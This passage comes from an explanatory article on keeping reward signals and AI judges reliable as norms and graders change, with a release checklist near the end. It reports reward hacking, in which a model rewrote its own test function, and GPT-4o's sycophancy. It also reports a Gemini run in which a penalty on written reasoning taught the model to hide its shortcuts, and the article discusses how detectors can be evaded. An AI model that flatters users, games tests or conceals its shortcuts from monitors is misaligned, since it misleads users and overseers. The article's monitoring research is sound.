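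An AI that barely changed could also score highly, because the century models gave similar answers about basic moral principles across the centuries. These models may also be more modern than their dates suggest. They began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, and another modern model cleaned the historical sources and translated older language. When asked how God relates to the King, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people often consider the King to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopaedia than a medieval subject.

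In the paper's pseudocode for PG-Coevolve, the AI learns from each century's original model, not from the simulated people it has already influenced. Its influence never affects the feedback it receives, so the task can't show whether faster tracking would make the signal easier to steer.

The texts may not record moral progress. Qiu and colleagues give the abolition of slavery as an example of progress, but their scoring treats later values as the target whether or not they are better, so a later century with worse values would count as an advance. The texts are also almost entirely in English, and the mix of sources changes over time, so a decline in religious language could partly reflect a shift from sermons to legal documents. ProgressGym therefore measures change in surviving writing. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that extending trends may not anticipate new moral concepts, which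 seem to have driven much past progress.

### Revising the norm on the record

Developers cannot determine from dates or historical trends which changes to accept. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that the public help decide through a recorded procedure. Their proposal concerns national AI models trained to follow a written constitution, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would rule on them. Each provision would carry a record of who wrote it and why.

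The committee would mark every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it persists after informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. It keeps a main wording alongside one or more minority wordings. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open until the model is in use, for example where countries' laws conflict. The committee would revisit contested provisions at regular reviews and could make a minority wording the main one.

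Such a record would give developers information that a discount doesn't. If the committee decided in March that the assistant should state risks first, developers would know which comparisons to relabel and wouldn't have to wait 14 rounds. If the committee had rejected the change, a surge of ratings in favour of it would be a reason to investigate.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. Developers held half the seats, and the simulation assumed that all of them acted in good faith. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed with up to 55% malicious citizens when those citizens proposed harmful provisions, up to 80% when they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and up to 65% when they mixed the two attacks.

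Much of this is due to the trusted developers. When 55% of citizens are malicious, about 14 of the 50 committee members are malicious. Each of them votes for a harmful proposal 95% of the time, and the other 36 members do so by mistake 15% of the time, so the proposal gets about 18 or 19 votes, short of the 25 it needs. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious and launched mixed attacks, almost all the provisions adopted by a committee with 25% developers were harmful in the typical run, while a committee with 75% developers adopted almost no harmful provisions.

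The simulation gives each provision a fixed label, harmful or harmless, so it tests resistance to attack but not how well the procedure handles changing values. It also does not include an AI that influences both citizens and developers. Even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting for review at the end of a run. Adding developer seats made the simulated constitution safer, but in practice it would also give the companies that train the models more control over the norm the public uses to judge them.

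## Measuring over-optimisation when the yardstick changes

With a fixed signal, developers can detect over-optimisation by plotting the signal's score alongside the gold judge's and looking for the point where the first keeps rising but the second starts to fall. After a revision, the signal's scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones because they come from a different version of the signal. The gold judge's scores can also become misleading if developers chose that judge for a norm that people have since changed. A drop in either score may then have nothing to do with the policy.

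### Scores without a common scale

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. R1 might give a concise reply 2 and a padded one 1, while another reward model gives them 102 and 101. Both predict that people choose the concise reply 73% of the time, and both fit the data equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary. Each prompt also has its own arbitrary zero point, because raters only compare replies to the same prompt. R2 might score every answer about pensions five points higher than R1 does and still rank them in the same order.

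The size of the gaps does mean something, but it partly reflects how consistent the raters were. If the raters behind R1 chose the concise reply 73% of the time and less careful raters behind R2 chose it 60% of the time, the gap shrinks from 1 to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though both groups prefer the same reply. A fall in the average reward from 3.1 to 1.4 at a revision may therefore not mean that the replies got worse.

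Wolf and colleagues partly address this by rescaling each reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one before comparing them. They rely on a result from STARC, a framework by Joar Skalse and colleagues for measuring differences between reward functions. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change how a reward function ranks policies, though multiplying does change how strongly the reward competes with a KL penalty. Rescaling removes a shift that applies to all prompts, but not one that applies only to some, such as five extra points for pensions.

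Win rates avoid both problems. Developers store one reference reply for each of, say, 1,000 prompts, and count how often a version scores the policy's reply above the reference. Any constant attached to a prompt cancels, and only the order of the two scores matters. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better a reply is, and it stops being informative once the policy beats the references nearly every time. Developers then have to find stronger references and rescore the old checkpoints against them.

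### Old labels, moving reference models and vanishing criteria

Developers often check a new reward model on comparisons held out from its training. After the norm changes, this check can favour the wrong version. If the norm has reversed on 20% of the pairs, a perfect R2 agrees with only 80% of the old labels, while an outdated R1 could agree with all of them. Each label therefore needs a date, and developers have to relabel the affected pairs before using them to choose between versions.

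The KL divergence on a training chart has a similar weakness, because it measures distance from a reference model and resets to zero when developers make the current policy the new reference. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued from an earlier round started the next one already far from the original supervised model.

The distances from successive rounds don't add up either. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, four rounds of 20 nats in the same direction take the policy about 4² × 20 = 320 nats from its starting point. The gold score in Wolf and colleagues' first round collapsed beyond about 200 nats. If the four rounds alternate between opposite directions, the policy ends up where it started. This arithmetic is exact for normal distributions with equal spread and only a rough guide for language models. A chart that restarts each round would show 20 nats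 four times in both cases. Developers can keep the original model and log the distance from it in every round, whichever model the penalty is measured from.

Rubrics that change during training can also hide progress. Some systems, such as DR Tulu, drop added criteria once every answer passes them, which flattens the training curve. For example, if a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and half the answers meet each one, the average score is 0.5. After some training, every answer meets four of them, which would raise the average to 0.7. The system then replaces those four with new criteria that half the answers meet, and the logged average returns to 0.5, the same score it would show if the policy had learned nothing.

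Scoring saved answers against a frozen list of criteria solves the problem of a changing yardstick, and it can take little extra compute. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues have the judge grade all of a prompt's criteria in one call, so they can log the score on the full rubric without extra calls.

### Scoring every checkpoint with every version

To separate changes in the policy from changes in the signal, developers need saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and working copies of every version of the signal. They then score each checkpoint with each version, using the same prompts and the same reference replies. These numbers are illustrative, and all of them are win rates in per cent:

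| Who scores | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 60 | 72 |
| R2 | 52 | 58 |
| Fresh human labels, case A | 53 | 49 |
| Fresh human labels, case B | 50 | 57 |

R1 was in force at the earlier checkpoint and R2 at the later one, so the training log shows 60 followed by 58. This looks like a slight decline. The table splits it into two parts:

- policy part: 58 − 52 = +6, the change between checkpoints under R2
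- signal part: 52 − 60 = −8, the change between versions at the earlier checkpoint

Together they give the logged change of −2. By R2's standard the policy improved, and the decline came from the revision.

The split depends on the order of the steps. Measured under R1, the policy part is 72 − 60 = +12, and the signal part at the later checkpoint is 58 − 72 = −14, which also adds up to −2. The first split is usually more useful, because developers want to know whether the policy has improved by the current standard. But the policy's gain is +12 under R1 and only +6 under R2, so the replies that account for the difference are a good place to look for an exploit.

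Both versions score the later checkpoint higher, but they could share a fault. Checking this requires fresh labels from people who apply the current norm to both checkpoints. Cases A and B have identical training logs but different fresh labels. In case A, the win rate from these labels falls from 53 to 49 while R2's rises by 6, so the policy is over-optimising. In case B, it rises from 50 to 57, close to the gain R2 measured, and there is no sign of over-optimisation.

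The same people should label both checkpoints over the same period, in random order and without knowing which is which. Otherwise a change of raters could look like a change in the policy. With 1,000 labels per checkpoint, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a fall of 4 points could be due to chance. Developers would need about 2,500 labels per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point fall at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces the number of labels needed.

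Scoring with the versions themselves is cheaper. Using five versions to score twenty checkpoints on 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 scores. If the criteria change at every step, developers could keep one version from every hundred steps. They should save the judge model and its instructions where they can, because a supplier may change or withdraw a model it hosts.

### Finding out why the signal part fell

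The signal part of −8 may have arisen because R2 penalises an exploit that R1 rewarded, because the norm changed, or because the revision is faulty. To tell these apart, developers can take replies that beat the reference under R1 but lose to it under R2, and ask people to judge each one by both the old and the new written guidelines.

| Judged by the old guidelines | Judged by the new guidelines | Likely explanation |
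|---|---|---|
| R2 is right | R2 is right | R1 rewarded an exploit |
| R1 is right | R2 is right | The norm changed |
| R1 is right | R1 is right | The revision is faulty |

Most revisions will change the win rate for several reasons at once. If it falls from 60% to 52% over 1,000 prompts, the net loss of 80 wins might consist of 130 wins lost and 50 gained. Raters might attribute 70 of the lost wins to an exploit, 40 to the new norm and 20 to mistakes in R2. They also need to check the 50 gains, since a faulty revision can introduce a new exploit while it removes an old one. To judge both the losses and the gains, raters need a written record of how the guidelines changed.

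People's criteria can also shift while they grade. A rater who has read padded replies all morning may start to penalise padding that she accepted earlier. Developers can measure this by putting the same few dozen pairs at the start and end of a labelling session. If raters reverse 10% of their answers, and they switch to the longer reply as often as to the shorter one, the reversals are probably noise. If nearly all the reversals go against the longer reply, the raters have become stricter about length, and the early and late labels reflect slightly different norms.

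### When a supplier replaces the judge

Many signals use a general-purpose language model as the judge. If its supplier replaces the model, the signal has a new version even though nobody has edited the rubric. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a newer judge is often no better than the old one. They compared Qwen3 judges with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets, and only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a robust gain over the next size down. With MiniMax's models, no release gave a robust gain over the one before it.

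People also commonly assume that newer judges are harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on 348 machine-learning research proposals with known defects. They had the old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals with the same instructions. They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b),

where z is the judge's assessment of a proposal on each criterion, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is an offset, and g turns the result into a mark.

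An upgrade can change any of these. If only b changes, every proposal's score moves in the same direction and their order stays the same, so developers can convert the old scores to the new scale. If w changes, some pairs of proposals swap places, and no conversion formula can recover the new order from the old scores, so developers have to score everything again. If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score, and developers shouldn't use it.

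| Upgrade | Average shift on the main pool, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | Offset |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | Loss of resolution |

Gemma's scores changed little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same mark. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from clean ones, so anyone who read only the explanations would have missed the failure. The same Mistral version did not collapse in this way when it reviewed code.

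Even a single model version ranks some proposals differently when it scores them all twice. Zhang and Yang measured this baseline and found that upgrading the model raised turnover in the top 30% above it by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the difference, so it is less likely that the new versions scored differently just because they knew more.

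Under GRPO, a uniform shift in scores would change the reported scores but not what the policy learns, while a change in how replies are ranked would affect both. Loss of resolution would leave the policy little to learn from, because more groups of replies would receive identical scores. For example, if a judge has a 93% chance of giving each reply a particular mark, independently of the others, all eight replies in a group will get that mark 56% of the time.

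Zhang and Yang propose that developers audit a new version of a judge with about 200 judge calls before switching to it. The audit uses a small set of *anchors*, items of known quality from the domain where the judge will work. Developers reject the new judge if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates good anchors from bad ones. They rescore everything if the two versions agree with each other on the ranking of items less than each agrees with itself across repeated runs. If the new judge passes these checks but more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, they calibrate.

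When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, this audit recommended calibration. A larger test supported the diagnosis, and calibration reduced disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19%. But the estimated shift was 0.45 standard deviations using the anchors and 0.73 in the larger test. For Gemma, the estimate from the anchors was too high. The anchors seem better for identifying the type of problem than for estimating its size. Zhang and Yang also set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the audit needs more tests on upgrades they didn't choose.

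### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

Suppliers don't always announce changes to judge models. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that tests whether a falling score comes from the product or its judge. It uses 200 anchors with fixed human labels, and the current judge re-scores one after every five new items. The product can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The same reasoning applies when a policy in training takes the place of the product.

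The monitor has to distinguish a real change in the judge from noise, even though people check it constantly. In Li's method, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 for each of five grading scales and each direction of change, and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed in that direction. It raises an alarm when a stake reaches 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and each stake has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. There are ten stakes, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often people check.

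Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new anchor score, which he describes as the usual industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Developers face the same risk if they test for a fall in the gold score at every checkpoint. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

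Li tested the monitor by replacing one Gemini model with another that was slightly more lenient. The monitor identified a change of judge in all 60 runs with assistant replies and in 50 of 60 with summaries. In a harder test, he told the judge to grade more strictly, which made the product appear to get worse. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with assistant replies and in all 120 with summaries. To do this, it had to wait for up to 300 more items before attributing a change to the product. Too few anchors can make the monitor misleading. With only 50, re-scored a quarter as often, it attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge to the product.

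The method assumes that the human labels on the anchors are still right. Li acknowledges that if the standard itself changes, disagreement between the judge and the labels is weaker evidence that the judge is wrong until someone refreshes the anchors. When developers revise the signal on purpose, refreshed anchors can also help test the revision. If a new norm changes the labels on 30 of 200 anchors, R2 should change its verdict on roughly those 30 and keep it on the other 170. If it also reverses 40 of the 170, the revision has changed verdicts it was not meant to change. *PromptOps* (2026), which covers maintaining judges' instructions, warns that a change that corrects known failures can cause new errors on cases the judge used to handle well.

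A judge that scores the anchors perfectly may still misjudge the policy's latest replies. *PromptOps* uses "judge drift" to describe an unchanged judge that comes to agree less with the intended human standard because the cases or the application's policies have changed. The drift is virtual when only the kinds of cases change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on older models' responses struggled to evaluate those of newer, stronger models. Retraining the judges on newer responses helped substantially and made them at most slightly worse at evaluating older ones. Developers should therefore add newly labelled replies from recent checkpoints to the anchors in every round, and keep the old anchors for comparison.

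### Measuring the gap between signal and gold judge

A comparison of average scores can miss a small number of very bad replies. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of scores from the proxy with the whole distribution from the gold model. After rescaling both, they calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), whose square is

average similarity within the proxy's scores + average similarity within the gold scores − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

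The similarity between two scores a and b is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice of similarity function is e^(−(a − b)²/2).

For example, a proxy might score half the replies at +1 and half at −1, while the gold model scores nine in ten at +0.33 and one in ten at −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The average similarity is 0.57 within the proxy's scores, 0.82 within the gold scores and 0.55 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.57 + 0.82 − 1.10, or about 0.28, whereas identical distributions would give zero. The difference comes from the one reply in ten that the gold model rates very low.

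Wolf and colleagues used the MMD to measure the divergence at high KL in their experiments. In every round, the MMD fell at first and then rose again, with the fastest rise in round one.

The measure compares two collections of scores without checking which reply received which score, so it can fail to detect a complete reversal of the norm. For example, if R1 gives four replies scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and R2 gives the same replies 4, 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical and the discrepancy is zero. Developers should also check how often two versions rank the same pair of replies differently, which in this example is every time.

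Rubrics allow a more detailed comparison, because two judges can grade the same criterion. Yang and colleagues track two measures. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. In their 8-billion-parameter medical runs, the two judges graded the replies from step 600 as follows:

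| Share of criteria | Without dropout | With about half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge marks as met | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| Gold judge marks as met | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| Overclaimed | 41.5% | 37.9% |
| Met according to the gold judge only | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The training judge's figures are nearly the same for the two policies. Without dropout, the training judge's pass rate exceeds the gold judge's by 87.7 − 48.7 = 39 points. This gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share that only the gold judge accepts. Nearly all the errors here go in one direction, so the gap summarises them well. If a judge made many errors in both directions, they would cancel, and the gap could be close to zero even though the judge was often wrong.

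Yang and colleagues look at whether the gold and training scores diverge, not at the size of the gap, because the gold judge may have biases of its own. A judge that is always five points too strict lowers its whole curve by five points, but it can't make the gold score fall while the training score rises. They acknowledge that a bias that varies with the policy's replies could cause this divergence. Replacing either judge partway through the run could also cause it. If the new gold judge is five points stricter, the chart shows a sudden fall unrelated to the policy, unless developers rescore the earlier checkpoints.

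The gold judge in this experiment cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions, generate ten replies to each prompt, and measure the log-probability that the same policy assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the average is −0.7 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.2. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

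In each of the four runs, this gap closely followed the score from three stronger judges, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that score. The training judge's score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so developers relying on it would have had no reason to stop earlier. Calculating the gap doesn't require a judge, so replacing the judge can't directly change it. Rewriting the rubric can, so developers would have to recalculate the gap for old checkpoints with the new text. Faults in the rubric won't show up in the gap.

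### Responding to an alarm

Once a detector can flag individual replies as exploits, developers have to decide whether to use it in training. They can subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged replies, or screen those replies out so that the policy learns nothing from them. Or they can keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide when to stop and investigate.

A 2025 benchmark compared penalties with screening. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model write its own version of the function that tested its code. Without any intervention, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it exploited it on 79% of test problems, compared with almost none before. The researchers tried each intervention in three training runs.

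With a perfect detector, penalties reduced the hacking rate to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Neither harmed the model's programming. Less accurate detectors showed a clearer difference:

- A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right about 80% of the time during training. With penalties there was no hacking. With screening, one of the three runs learned to hack.
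- A language-model judge was right only about half the time, although it caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks. Penalties still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to hack.

Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But penalties did more damage when the detector was wrong, because the model learned to avoid legitimate code. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening scored 2.3 percentage points higher on programming than those trained with penalties.

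The penalty run that failed used a detector that was 90% accurate, which still left hacking worthwhile on problems the model couldn't solve. A correct solution earned 3 points, correct formatting earned another 0.5, and the penalty for a detected hack was 3. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it, for an average of 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. An honest but wrong solution earned only 0.5. To remove the incentive, the penalty has to exceed 3 points divided by the share of hacks that the detector catches, which is about 3.3 points at 90% and 6 points at 50%. Larger penalties also make false alarms more harmful.

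In some runs, screening failed because the detector discarded so many replies that the few hacks it missed made up a large part of what remained, and the model quickly learned from them. In one such run, the replies grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long replies. In runs where the model learned to hack, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. This drop is what one would expect if the model were learning to evade detection, but there were too few of these runs to establish that it was.

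When norms change, false alarms become more likely because a detector trained under the old norm may flag replies that the new one favours. Penalising those replies would train the assistant away from what people want, while screening them out would only stop it from learning from them. Penalties therefore seem best for behaviour that no likely revision of the norm would permit, such as inventing statistics or tampering with tests. Screening is safer for behaviour that a later norm might permit, provided developers monitor how many replies it removes.

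Using a detector in training makes it part of the signal, so the policy can learn to exploit it. The policy may hide the behaviour instead of stopping it, as Google found in 2026 when a Gemini training run accidentally penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. A low flag rate is then weak evidence that the policy has stopped hacking. Developers who train against one detector should keep a second out of training, preferably one that uses different information, such as human labels instead of the model's activations.

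If only the second detector triggers, more training against the same signal is likely to make the problem worse. Developers can return to the last checkpoint at which scores from fresh labels were still improving, or to the supervised model if the exploit is already well established at that checkpoint. They need to correct the signal before they resume training, and rescore the saved checkpoints with the corrected version.

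## Three published cases of changed reward signals at AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT, four days after the release began, because the update had made the model sycophantic. A year later, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a different reward. In October 2026, Google described a penalty that had taught a model not to disclose its shortcuts. The companies wrote all three accounts themselves and decided what to include. Neither company published a full ablation, which would repeat the training with one change removed at a time to find which was responsible.

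### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built its model updates. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for release. Reinforcement learning used several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the reply. The weights on these rewards shaped how the model behaved.

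OpenAI wanted the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

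Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the scores by 0.2 points towards flattery. Testing either change alone would at most show the frank reply's lead narrowing to 0.1, but with both changes the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and training starts to favour it.

The target norm hadn't changed, since OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. This looks like the first of the four routes of exploitation, in which the policy exploits the current version of the signal.

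The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm well-meaning ones. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compared the old model with the new one by giving the new one to a small number of users, and those users seemed to like the new model.

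That result deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them whether or not its advice has improved. The tests also measured side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but flattery could plausibly improve those too.

Some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good numbers than to these vague doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

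The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. That night it changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing models earlier.

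The rollback doesn't show what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI reversed the whole update at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Even if the three changes named here were the only ones, separating their effects and interactions would take a training run for each combination, or 2³ = 8 runs. Meta's test with hearts is better evidence that a reward from user reactions can distort a model's behaviour, because Meta compared versions that gave hearts different weights.

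OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This is close to virtual drift, because the questions changed while the norm stayed the same. Flattery could do much more damage when someone asks about leaving a marriage or stopping medication than when they ask about a spreadsheet. Test questions from the previous year could therefore understate the harm even if they measured sycophancy accurately.

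The quick rollback also left users little time to grow used to flattery and carry that taste into the next reward.

### Goblins from a single personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

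Mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for their source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. One option, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)).

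OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same training tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the replies that mentioned creatures. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

It needn't have been strong. With the KL penalty described at the start, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(bonus/β), where the bonus is the extra reward the reply earns. Suppose one reply in 1,000 mentions a goblin, the bonus is 0.1 points and β is 0.05. The odds then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and roughly 7 replies in 1,000 mention a goblin. (OpenAI hasn't published the real values.)

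Checks on individual replies were unlikely to catch this, because the problem was how often goblins came up, which a judge can only notice by comparing many replies. OpenAI points out that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so a gold judge that read one reply at a time might approve nearly all of them.

Developers had applied the reward only when the model had its Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without them. OpenAI tracked both rates during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.03% without them would have tripled to about 0.09%. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the instructions to responses without them. That seems likely, but something else could have raised both rates, and only a training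 run without the Nerdy reward would show whether it did.

The habit could then pass into later models through reused data. Developers often save a model's replies and use them as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, which produces the supervised model. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

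This is the second route, in which an exploit survives a revision. In the example with invented numbers, a new model that learned to imitate the old one's replies would start with about 7 goblin replies in 1,000 even if developers had removed the bonus. If they had kept the bonus, another full round of training would raise the rate to about 52 in 1,000.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. That works if the supervised model doesn't already have the unwanted habit. The goblin habit was already in the supervised fine-tuning data, so a restart would have brought it back.

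OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins. The instruction suppresses the behavior without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that turns the instruction off for users who want the model to mention goblins.

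Mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone thinks to look for them. If a reward had instead trained the financial assistant to understate risks slightly, the same reuse of data could have passed that habit on, and filtering by a list of words would not have removed it. OpenAI also mentions the reuse of replies containing goblins in preference data, which could train the next reward model to give high scores to whatever the last one scored highly.

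### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this reasoning. Even if the grading criterion stayed the same, letting a grader see more of the model's output created a new version of the reward signal.

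Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small existing run that Google went back to in order to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning. The run was "not part of any production model", so Gemini 4 Argon didn't come out of it.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In this run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

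If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled, while the number of openly discussed ones fell by about 10%. Hacking terms could still fall by 61%, as they did, because a model might admit to a shortcut once instead of three times. A developer who tracked only the terms would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter.

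Google also looked at a comparable run after it had removed the visibility of the model's reasoning, and the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation in the three cases, and it suggests that the penalty is the likely reason the model stopped talking about hacking. But it compares only two runs, so chance or other details of the training could explain some of the difference.

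Like GPT-4o, the policy exploited the version of the reward signal in use at the time, but its exploit also weakened a method of detecting exploits. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of its training.

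Showing a grader the model's reasoning 8 per cent of the time can still matter. If the grader deducts 3 points for an admitted shortcut whenever it can see the reasoning, admitting one lowers the score by an average of 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points, while keeping quiet doesn't lower it. Whether this changes the model's behaviour depends on how often the grader actually penalises admissions.

OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models during reinforcement learning, and published evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's result may differ from Google's because a grader can see a model's reasoning without penalizing what it reveals. Google's grader specifically penalized the behaviour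 that developers would want the model to disclose.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments on language models trained in toy environments. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, the model also left this out of its reasoning, which they hadn't penalised. This effect did not appear in Google's comparison run, so it may depend on the task or on what the penalty covers. Developers who never grade the reasoning should still check whether it continues to match what the model does.

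### A release checklist

The target norm stayed the same in all three cases, and none of them provides evidence that a policy behaved with a later revision in mind. They are more useful as a guide to ordinary mistakes. Before releasing a model trained on a changed signal, developers could take these steps:

1. List every change to the signal since the last release, including changes to what each grader can see. A log of graders' inputs could have revealed Google's accident without any analysis of the model's behaviour.

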